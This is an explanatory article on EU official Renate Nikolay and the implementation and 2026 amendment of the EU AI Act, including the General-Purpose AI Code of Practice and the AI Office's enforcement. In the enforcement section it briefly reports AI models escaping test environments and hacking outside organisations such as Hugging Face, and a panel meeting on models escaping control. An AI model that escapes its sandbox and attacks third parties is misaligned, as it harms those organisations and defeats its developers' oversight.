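# Renate Nikolay on implementing the EU AI Act

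## Nikolay's career and place in the Commission's work on AI

Renate Nikolay is a German lawyer and European Union official. Since 1 December 2022 she has been a Deputy Director-General at DG CNECT (Communications Networks, Content and Technology), the European Commission's digital department. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and oversees their application. One of those laws, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems and models according to the risk they pose. Nikolay has spoken for the Commission on how to apply the Act, especially in the European Parliament, where she defended amending it before it applied in full.

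Nikolay is responsible for online platforms, telecoms, data, media and international relations. She does not run the AI Office, the directorate of DG CNECT that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The EU's official directory lists that office under a different deputy.

### The AI Act's design and original timetable

The Act mostly regulates what people do with AI. In *Demystifying the AI Act*, a talk in Luxembourg, Lucilla Sioli (2026) presented it as a product safety law that covers uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The Act places few requirements on facial recognition software when it unlocks its owner's phone, but very strict ones when police use it on a crowd in real time.

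The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk, with examples. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The original text had eight bans. A ninth, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026.

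High-risk systems are the category below banned ones. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws in Annex I already regulate, such as a medical device. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it, keep logs, make human oversight possible and put it through a conformity assessment before sale. The organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents.

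The rules for the two lower levels are much lighter. Chatbots and deepfakes must be disclosed, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Spam filters and AI in video games, Sioli's examples of the lowest level, face no rules specific to that level.

General-purpose AI models fit badly into this scheme, because a model that can write code, summarise a contract and answer medical questions has no single use to classify. The Act therefore has separate rules for the companies that provide them. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft and attack. Under the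 2024 text, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 is one way for providers to show that they comply.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its authors spread its application over three years:

- **February 2025:** the bans, and a duty on companies to see that staff who work with AI understand it.
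- **August 2025:** the duties for providers of general-purpose models. Member states also had until 2 August to name the national authorities that supervise most of the other rules. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that a week before the deadline some had yet to complete the formal step.
- **August 2026:** most of what remained, including the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, the disclosure duties and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.
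- **August 2027:** the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), an amendment that became law in June 2026, later postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. When Nikolay argued for it, the legal deadline for the Annex III uses was still August 2026.

### What a deputy director-general does

The Commission divides its staff into directorates-general, which resemble the ministries of a national government. One of them, DG CNECT, drafts and carries out digital policy and funds technology. It also enforces the EU's rules for online platforms, digital markets and AI, according to its Commission page, *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. The department's directory entry at the Publications Office of the EU, *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, lists Roberto Viola as the Director-General,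 who heads the department. Deputies each oversee a group of directorates, which are made up of several units each.

Commissioners are politicians who oversee the Commission's departments. A national government proposes a candidate, the Commission's President assigns the portfolio, and the European Parliament votes on the whole team. Agence Europe's *Finland's Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty* described in September 2024 how Finland put Virkkunen forward and President Ursula von der Leyen made her an Executive Vice-President responsible for digital issues. The Commission itself appoints senior officials such as deputy directors-general, without a parliamentary vote, and they remain civil servants with a duty of loyalty under the EU's Staff Regulations.

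The commissioners decide collectively what to propose, and an official like Nikolay who then appears before a parliamentary committee or at a conference is there to explain and defend the result. Her public statements are therefore good evidence of the Commission's position and the reasons it gave, but weak evidence of her own views. If she had doubted that the Act should be changed, a hearing would have been the wrong place to say so. The emphasis and choice of examples may be her own, though even these can come from a briefing. Commission press releases and remarks by Virkkunen, in turn, are not records of what Nikolay said.

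### From trade policy to digital policy

Nikolay studied law at the Free University of Berlin and took a master's degree in Washington as a Fulbright scholar. At the German economics ministry, she was private secretary to the country's G7 "sherpa", the official who prepares the G7 summits. She then worked as a diplomat at Germany's mission to the EU. The fullest account of her career is *Renate Nikolay*, a biography on the website of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank.

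She moved to the Commission's trade department in November 2003 and worked on Vietnam's entry into the World Trade Organization. A year later she joined the cabinet, or private office, of the Trade Commissioner, Peter Mandelson, and stayed on under his successor, Catherine Ashton. She was on the negotiating teams for the Doha Round of world trade talks and for the free trade agreement with South Korea, which was finalised in 2009. When Ashton became the EU's first High Representative for foreign affairs under the new treaty rules, Nikolay went with her as an adviser. She handled relations with the European Parliament while Ashton set up the EU's diplomatic service, and also covered relations with Asia, particularly China.

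From 2011 to 2014 she led a justice department unit that dealt with other EU institutions and foreign governments. Its negotiations included one with the United States on protecting personal data that police forces exchange.

Nikolay's next and longest post, from November 2014 to November 2022, was head of cabinet, or chief of staff, to Věra Jourová, who was Commissioner for Justice and Consumers and then Vice-President for Values and Transparency. (The European Commission's summary gives January 2014 as the start date, but it also places her in the justice department until October of that year, so CERRE's date is better.) The European Commission lists the duties of one current head of cabinet, Antti Timonen, as managing the office, setting strategy, dealing with the other cabinets and handling senior appointments.

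In those eight years, before she came to DG CNECT, Nikolay played what CERRE calls a key role in adopting the EU's data protection reform, which includes the General Data Protection Regulation, a law with worldwide reach. The same biography credits her with a part in the talks on data transfers to the United States, the founding of the European Public Prosecutor's Office and a voluntary code of conduct on online hate speech that the Commission agreed with the platforms.

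The Commission chose her for the new post on 12 October 2022. Changeur reported it in *European Commission appoints four new Deputy Directors-General*, alongside appointments in agriculture, justice and trade. The Commission cited her "strong experience to represent the Commission at senior level" and her record as a negotiator in its official notice, which IEU Monitoring (2022) republished. It listed her fields as media policy, the digital transition, data privacy, consumer protection and the rule of law. It did not list AI, although the AI Act was then going through Parliament and Council.

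### The portfolio

The EU's official directory is the best evidence for who supervises what. The Publications Office of the EU's *Official Directory of the European Union* (2024), dated 16 April 2024, lists two deputies, who split DG CNECT between them. The office's *EU Whoiswho* (2025), dated 16 November 2025, lists three.

| Directorate | April 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry (Thomas Skordas) | Artificial Intelligence Office (Skordas) |
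| B | Digital Decade and Connectivity (**Nikolay**) | Digital Decade and Connectivity (**Nikolay**) |
| C | Digital Excellence and Science Infrastructure (Skordas) | Enabling and Emerging Technologies (Skordas) |
| D | Policy Strategy and Outreach (**Nikolay**) | Online Platforms: Economy (**Nikolay**) |
| E | Future Networks (Skordas) | Future Networks (Skordas) |
| F | Platforms Policy and Enforcement (**Nikolay**) | Online Platforms: Society (**Nikolay**) |
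| G | Data (**Nikolay**) | Data (**Nikolay**) |
| H | Digital Society, Trust and Cybersecurity (Skordas) | Cybersecurity and Trust (Despina Spanou) |
| I | Media Policy (**Nikolay**) | Media Policy (**Nikolay**) |

Nikolay's directorates kept the same letters, but the work of Directorate D changed. In 2024 it handled research coordination, planning, communication and international affairs. By late 2025 platform regulation had expanded to take up both D and F, and research coordination had moved to Skordas. Nikolay kept the international team as a separate unit, DDG2.01, "International Affairs and Policy Outreach", under Olivier Bringer. The changes fit a restructuring that MLex's *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams* reported was planned for 1 July, apparently of 2025.

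In July 2026, the Publications Office of the EU's entry for Nikolay, *Deputy Director-General in charge of Directorates B, D, F, G & I*, still listed those five directorates and the one unit. Directorate A therefore reported to Skordas in April 2024 and November 2025, and it was still outside Nikolay's remit in July 2026.

Speaker biographies match the directory and add some detail. According to MWC Barcelona's *Renate Nikolay*, from the telecoms industry's trade fair in March 2026, she oversees enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, and of the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms. It also lists connectivity, data, media and "international and interinstitutional relations" among her responsibilities. Global Data Innovation's *Renate Nikolay* has nearly the same list, and neither biography mentions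 the AI Office.

In Brussels, "interinstitutional" describes dealings between the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. This part of the job probably explains why Nikolay defended changes to a law that a colleague's directorate enforces day to day.

### The AI Office

The European Commission (2024) created the AI Office by a decision in January 2024, some months before the AI Act became law. The decision, parts of which appear in AALEP's *The European Artificial Intelligence Office*, placed the Office inside DG CNECT rather than setting up a new agency. It gave the Office the job of implementing and enforcing the coming regulation. The Office was also to contribute to the EU's approach to international AI initiatives and to policies that help society and the economy benefit from AI.

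In April 2024 Directorate A, under Sioli, still had a microelectronics unit alongside its AI teams. At the end of May, Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission was turning this directorate into the AI Office, with Sioli in charge and Kilian Gross heading its most important unit. The microelectronics unit later moved to Directorate C. By November 2025 the Office had six units, covering research and robotics, regulation and compliance, safety, innovation policy, "societal good" and health.

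Nikolay has no documented part in this, and the staffing suggests that the Office grew out of Skordas's side of the department. Five of the Office's six units had a permanent head in November 2025, and all five heads had led units in April 2024 in Directorates A, C or H, which were then under Skordas.

The sixth unit, AI safety, was the hardest to staff. It evaluates and tests general-purpose models, especially those with systemic risk. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would run it, but he was never appointed and Sioli stood in. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Delescluse got the post in December 2025 and that it had been vacant since the Office began work. A month earlier, he had been acting head of a research strategy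 unit that reported to Skordas.

The Office's work extends well beyond general-purpose models. In January 2026 Sioli listed guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, an EU database of high-risk systems and a second code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content. The Office also runs a help desk that answers companies' questions about the Act. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* how Virkkunen answered a member of Parliament who doubted that the EU had the expertise to supervise advanced models. Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, and that from August 2026 companies would have to answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models.

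The Office's tasks come closest to Nikolay's in international work. Her unit handles DG CNECT's foreign relations in general, while the Office has its own mandate for international initiatives on AI. The department also has a specialist adviser on the international side of AI, Juha Heikkilä. In November 2025, the Publications Office of the EU listed him outside the directorates of all three deputies.

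## The case for amending the AI Act before it fully applied

For most of 2025 the Commission refused calls to pause the AI Act. It did so in July and again on 22 September, when Yvo Volman, the director for data at DG CNECT and one of Nikolay's subordinates, told the Parliament's civil liberties committee (LIBE) that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). But he did not rule out delaying parts of the Act. When asked about this, he said only that the Commission was focusing on supporting companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*.

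On 19 November the Commission proposed a partial delay as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, one half of a package to simplify EU digital law. The other half would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and several other laws on data and cybersecurity.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission set out its reasons for amending the Act in the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Some governments had still not named the authorities that would supervise compliance with the high-risk duties, and the harmonised standards were late. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust but does not specify which tests prove it. European standards bodies supply that detail at the Commission's request, and a company that follows the published standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty.

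The Commission therefore wanted to tie the deadline to the standards. The high-risk duties would begin after it had formally decided that enough support was available through standards, guidelines or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. They would start six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. Without a decision, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

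Under the 2024 Act, a company selling software for ranking job applicants, an Annex III use, had to comply from 2 August 2026. Under the proposal, it could not have known its deadline in advance. A Commission decision on 1 February 2027 would have made the deadline 1 August 2027, and without a decision it would have been 2 December 2027. The Commission told national officials in a presentation, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), that a decision after 2 June 2027 would not change the deadline.

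Four other changes had little to do with the calendar:

- The Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias where this was "strictly necessary". The Commission wanted to extend this permission to all AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them, and to lower the test to "necessary".
- A provider whose system falls in a high-risk area can conclude that it is not high-risk after all, because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. Software that merely puts CVs into a common format might qualify. The Act still required the provider to register the system in a public EU database. The proposal dropped that step, though the provider would have to document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.
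- Companies would lose their duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The Commission and the member states would instead have to encourage them to do so.
- The AI Office would supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission put the extra work at 53 full-time posts, against 117 if national authorities did it.

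The last of these changes affected Nikolay's own work, since her directorates enforce the Digital Services Act against the same platforms. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. It did no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no real policy options to compare.

### Nikolay's argument

Nikolay discussed the package with the internal market committee, IMCO, on 3 December 2025, while Virkkunen spoke to the industry committee, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. On 26 January 2026, Nikolay appeared before LIBE to discuss it with Ana Gallego Torres, the Director-General for Justice and Consumers. Two press reports on the LIBE hearing, Andrews's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* and Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"*,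 give fuller accounts of her reasoning.

Her main argument was about legal certainty. The standards meant to help companies comply were not ready, and she told the committee that the EU could either be "blind to that and simply run into this without legal certainty" or deal with the problem first. She compared the AI Act with the GDPR, which she had helped negotiate, and said the GDPR's history showed the danger of a fragmented approach.

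The GDPR is a single text, but separate national authorities apply it, so a company active in several countries can face several readings of the same article. The AI Act carries the same risk because national authorities supervise most of it. Without common standards, each would have to decide whether the training data behind a recruitment tool was good enough, and the same product could pass in one country and fail in another. A large company can pay lawyers to manage that risk, but a start-up may keep its product off the market. On this reasoning a delay helps the Act, because rules protect people better when companies can follow them and authorities can apply them consistently, even if they arrive late. Nikolay called the omnibus a "more proactive engagement with all the stakeholders", intended to have everyone ready when the Act applied in full.

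She also said European businesses had raised these concerns, and she cited Mario Draghi's report on EU competitiveness as a driving force. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in 2024 that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of heavy regulation.

Late standards are a reason to give companies more time, but not to end registration or the literacy duty, which do not depend on standards. The case for ending those rests on a separate argument about competitiveness, that the Act costs companies more than it should even when everything is ready.

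### The objections and Nikolay's replies

Ermert reported that almost all the political groups at the LIBE hearing criticised the package. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI bill, said the drafts reproduced the wishes of large technology companies "article by article". According to Andrews, McNamara specified US companies and asked whether EU laws would now stand only until a powerful lobby or a foreign government objected.

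Nikolay replied that the changes followed months of consultation and that the Commission had listened to the concerns of European businesses. She thus said whose requests the Commission had acted on, but did not explain the overlap McNamara described. That overlap is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a duty that burdens a German software firm usually burdens Google as well, and both will ask for its removal. Neither press report includes an answer from Nikolay to McNamara's question about precedent.

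Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish member, objected to the Commission reopening the Act, which had taken years to negotiate, before it fully applied. He wanted to see a record of the Commission's reasoning. Without one, he said, the Commission could not rebut the charge that it had bowed to outside pressure. Nikolay cited the GDPR and the missing standards, arguing that the problem was already visible and that waiting for the Act to apply would only let it happen. Her answer was a reasonable defence of acting early, but it did not provide the record he had asked for.

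Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, asked why a company should need fewer safeguards when it processes sensitive data with AI than when it uses other means. She said the change would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Gallego Torres replied that developing AI would not in itself count as a "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using personal data, and that companies would still have to meet the usual conditions. Neither report includes a reply from Nikolay. Gallego Torres's answer was more about personal data in general than the sensitive data Kaljurand had asked about. The Commission had answered national officials more directly in December, saying that "necessary" was already the GDPR's threshold in such cases and that the other safeguards would stay.

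There is no record of Nikolay answering two more objections. Birgit Sippel, a German social democrat, criticised letting companies decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. The 2024 Act already allowed this, but the proposal would have made those decisions harder for outsiders to see. Axel Voss, a German conservative who was more sympathetic to the aim, doubted that the drafts would bring legal certainty and did not want the Parliament to rush because of the Act's timetable.

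### Who asked for the delay

The Commission's consultation figures give Nikolay only limited support. Three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence that autumn drew 513, and 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate survey. The Commission reported broad agreement that some digital rules should be simpler to apply. But most of these exercises covered digital law in general, and the totals don't distinguish European companies from American ones, or requests for a delay from requests for clearer guidance.

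Named organisations are better evidence of support for amending the Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) dates the trade association's campaign to simplify the Act to early 2025 and its detailed recommendations to that June. The group wanted a delay to relieve the pressure, then a proper review of whether the Act works in practice, which was more than the Commission offered. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, called the proposed changes "meaningful steps". Stan's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (2026) reports that the German company Siemens helped to roll back the Act a few weeks before the EU made the company's chair its AI envoy.

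The French and German governments also backed simpler digital rules at a Berlin summit on the eve of the proposal, where the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, hoped for a "big bold step", according to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025).

European demand came well before the proposal, so Nikolay's reply to McNamara was accurate about where much of the pressure came from. But it does not show that Washington or Silicon Valley had no influence. DIGITALEUROPE's members include large US companies as well as European ones, which makes European and American demand hard to separate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 amid Digital Omnibus* republishes a news report that lists heading off criticism from Big Tech among the Commission's aims, along with cutting red tape and making Europe more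 competitive, though this is a journalist's reading of the Commission's motives.

### Whether missing standards required a new law

The application dates are in the Act itself, so the Commission could not move them on its own. Anyone who wanted more time needed an amendment in force before 2 August 2026.

Whether companies needed more time is less clear. The Commission itself told national officials that harmonised standards are voluntary and that providers can meet the high-risk duties without them. It was also preparing guidelines to fill the gap until the standards arrived. A recruitment software company could have tested its product, documented the results and defended its methods to a regulator in August 2026, although this would have cost more and carried more risk than following a published standard.

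The shortage of assessment bodies was also a problem for only some high-risk systems. The head of an association of testing companies told Euronews (2025) that the system could not fully function until governments had named their authorities. That was a serious obstacle for AI in products that need an outside check, such as many medical devices. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require one, so the recruitment company would have assessed its own software.

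The Commission also caused some of the delay. It was responsible for the guidelines, and its proposal listed about a dozen sets still in preparation, including guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The bodies writing the standards, by contrast, are independent of the Commission, which first requested the standards in 2023 and issued a further request in 2025.

Nikolay's argument therefore holds as a claim about cost and uncertainty, but it does not show that the Act was impossible to apply on time. The EU could have kept the date, published the guidelines and asked national authorities to be lenient in the first year. Companies would still have had a legal duty to comply, though, and would have had to trust 27 countries to be lenient in the same way. Differences in enforcement between those countries would have been the kind of fragmentation Nikolay warned about.

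### Whether the changes reduced safeguards

The Commission expected the amendments not to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they left its scope and substantive requirements alone. But the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, argued in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) that the package made substantive changes, presented as technical ones, without a full assessment of their impact. It warned that this could weaken existing safeguards and invite legal challenges. In *A Digital Omnibus* (2026), a study for the IMCO committee, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė likewise distinguished administrative simplification from more substantive changes.

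The critics had the better case on the proposal as written, because it changed the substance of the law. It lowered the test for using sensitive data to detect bias, took some systems out of a public database and removed a duty from companies. Each change was modest, and the Commission could point to the safeguards that remained, including the power of authorities to overrule a provider that wrongly classed its system as low-risk. The change on sensitive data could even protect people, since a company without data on ethnicity often cannot tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group.

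The delay also meant that a rejected job applicant would be without some rights for up to 16 more months. Rights that depend on a system being classed as high-risk, such as the right to an explanation of certain decisions, have no practical effect until the postponed chapter applies because, as the Commission explained to national officials, no system legally counts as high-risk before then.

Delaying the high-risk duties has the less visible effect of exempting more systems. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The proposal also clarified that the exemption covers every new copy of a system whose first copy was sold before the duties begin.

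The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee how EU data protection law is applied, issued a joint opinion on the AI proposal on 20 January 2026, six days before the LIBE hearing. Parliament and the governments then reversed much of what the critics had objected to.

### The law adopted in June 2026

In February, *AI Act Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) described doubts in the Parliament about giving the Commission more control over the timetable and the AI Office more power. The Council chose fixed dates over the Commission's flexible deadline on 13 March, and the Parliament's committees did the same five days later (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who co-led the negotiations with McNamara, asked for "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules" (European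 Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). "Stop the clock" was the usual name for the pause that the Commission had refused the previous September.

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

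| | Proposed in November 2025 | Adopted in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | Six months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Twelve months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | All AI systems and models, where "necessary" | All AI systems and models, where "strictly necessary" |
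| Systems that the provider considers not high-risk | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| AI literacy | Commission and member states encourage companies | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any particular level |
| AI Office | Wider supervision, with powers for the Commission to specify later | Wider supervision, with most powers written into the law |

Parliament and Council kept the extra time, the wider use of sensitive data and the larger role for the AI Office, but set tighter limits on the last two. The Office can now inspect company premises and fine the providers it supervises. Parliament and Council also added a ninth ban to the Act, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, and moved AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery rules.

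The recruitment company now has a single date, 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original. If it sells its software before then, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties. Versions for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Fixed dates gave companies the predictability that Nikolay had argued for, but they ended the link to the standards that had been the Commission's main justification. The duties will now apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. The law says only that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place "in due time".

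Some critics thought the changes did not go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called them more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only gained time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Civil-society groups, by contrast, were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

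## General-purpose AI, international cooperation and European technology

The June 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left the rules for general-purpose AI models on their original timetable, so the AI Office could start enforcing them in August 2026. Virkkunen and Commission spokespeople, rather than Nikolay, presented the Commission's position in press coverage of this work.

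### The Code of Practice

The AI Act sets the duties for general-purpose AI models in broad terms. For example, a company whose model poses systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or when. The Code of Practice fills in these details. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts published three drafts for comment. The Act had called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, then confirmed that the code met the Act's requirements, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the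 EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

The Code has three chapters. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced ones. Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form describing the model and how it was trained. Under the copyright chapter, it adopts a copyright policy and agrees, among other things, to respect website instructions that exclude crawlers. The safety chapter is much more demanding. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against those limits, protects it from theft and, when releasing it, sends the AI Office a report on the results. In *From Code to Compliance* (2025), Soder and Prović called the Code the world's first major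 effort to turn high-level AI safety principles into practice.

Signing the Code does not change a provider's legal duties, but a signatory may use it as evidence that it complies on transparency, copyright and systemic risk, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025). The Commission also promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods would get, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that refuses to sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own approach is good enough. Meta refused in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

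However, the Code offers limited protection. Unlike a harmonised standard, it gives no legal presumption of compliance. The Commission can still impose fines, though it must take commitments under the Code into account when setting them.

Early compliance was patchy. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had described their training data only in broad terms, although open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed summaries. The Commission could not yet fine providers for such vague descriptions.

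### Enforcement against model providers

Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. That spring it wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had offered access to a new model, but Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that once the enforcement powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Pisonero Hernández noted that Anthropic did offer ENISA access to the model.

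The AI Office's powers came into effect on 2 August. It can demand information and fine a company that fails to answer or gives a misleading reply. If the information is not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can require access to the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027.

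The Office also wants evidence from sources other than the companies themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for firms that build on another company's model to report suspected breaches by its provider. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to systemic risks.

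The first test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began. By late August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

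In October the Commission turned to the two incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, and also discussed how far people can monitor models and whether AI might improve itself.

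The Commission had not opened formal investigations by 6 December. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing them and could begin in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Even a formal investigation would not lead immediately to a fine, since a company can inspect the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. The procedural rules that provide for this took effect on 10 August and appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

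Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no case. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act partly supports that view, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission's case would be stronger for a model that was already on sale when the test took place, since the exemption covers only work before release.

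### The AI Pact

The AI Pact is more fully voluntary than the Code. The Commission set it up to encourage organisations to prepare for the AI Act before its duties applied. One part is a network for sharing advice through webinars and workshops, and joining it commits an organisation to very little. The network had more than 3,000 members by early 2026, according to *AI related EU Policy Initiatives* (2026).

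The other part consists of pledges, which more than 100 companies had signed by September 2024. Signatories make core commitments to adopt a strategy for governing their use of AI and working towards compliance, to identify which of their systems are likely to count as high-risk, and to promote AI literacy among their staff. They can add other commitments, such as human oversight or labelling deepfakes. The pledges are not legally binding.

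Such a pledge can help a company prepare. A bank that lists its AI systems early may discover that one of them helps decide who gets a loan, in time to test the system and fix its data before the law requires it. But the Commission cannot fine the bank for leaving that system off the list, and the pledge does not give a customer who is refused a loan the right to an explanation. The companies most willing to sign may also be those that would have prepared anyway.

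Speakers at a 2024 event presented the Pact as a framework for the period before the Act applied, according to Bird & Bird's *All you need is AI*. The amendment that Nikolay defended lengthened that period by 16 months for systems such as the bank's. During that time the Pact can help companies prepare, but it cannot replace the postponed duties. In the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office was not satisfied with what the companies had volunteered, and it could demand more only because a binding law gave it the power to do so.

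### International cooperation on AI

Nikolay's portfolio includes DG CNECT's international relations. In a German-language keynote published on the website of Austria's notaries, Nikolay (2024) told delegates from 27 countries that recent advances had put AI at the centre of debates worldwide, including at Davos and the Munich Security Conference. She also pointed to the first global resolution on AI, which the UN General Assembly had recently adopted. The United States sponsored the non-binding resolution, which encourages countries to make AI safe and trustworthy.

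The Commission's international talks on AI have mostly led to voluntary commitments. In 2023 it agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI with the G7 countries, and described the code as a complement to the AI Act's binding rules. The EU also has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Singapore that include AI, and in 2022 it agreed a roadmap with the United States on common approaches to measuring AI risks. Such agreements can make testing methods and definitions more alike without requiring either side to change its laws.

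The Commission has greater ambitions for the Act itself. On its page about the law, it describes the Act as the first legal framework on AI anywhere and says it "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". These ambitions rest on the idea of a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread because other governments copy them or because global companies find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere. The GDPR is the usual example.

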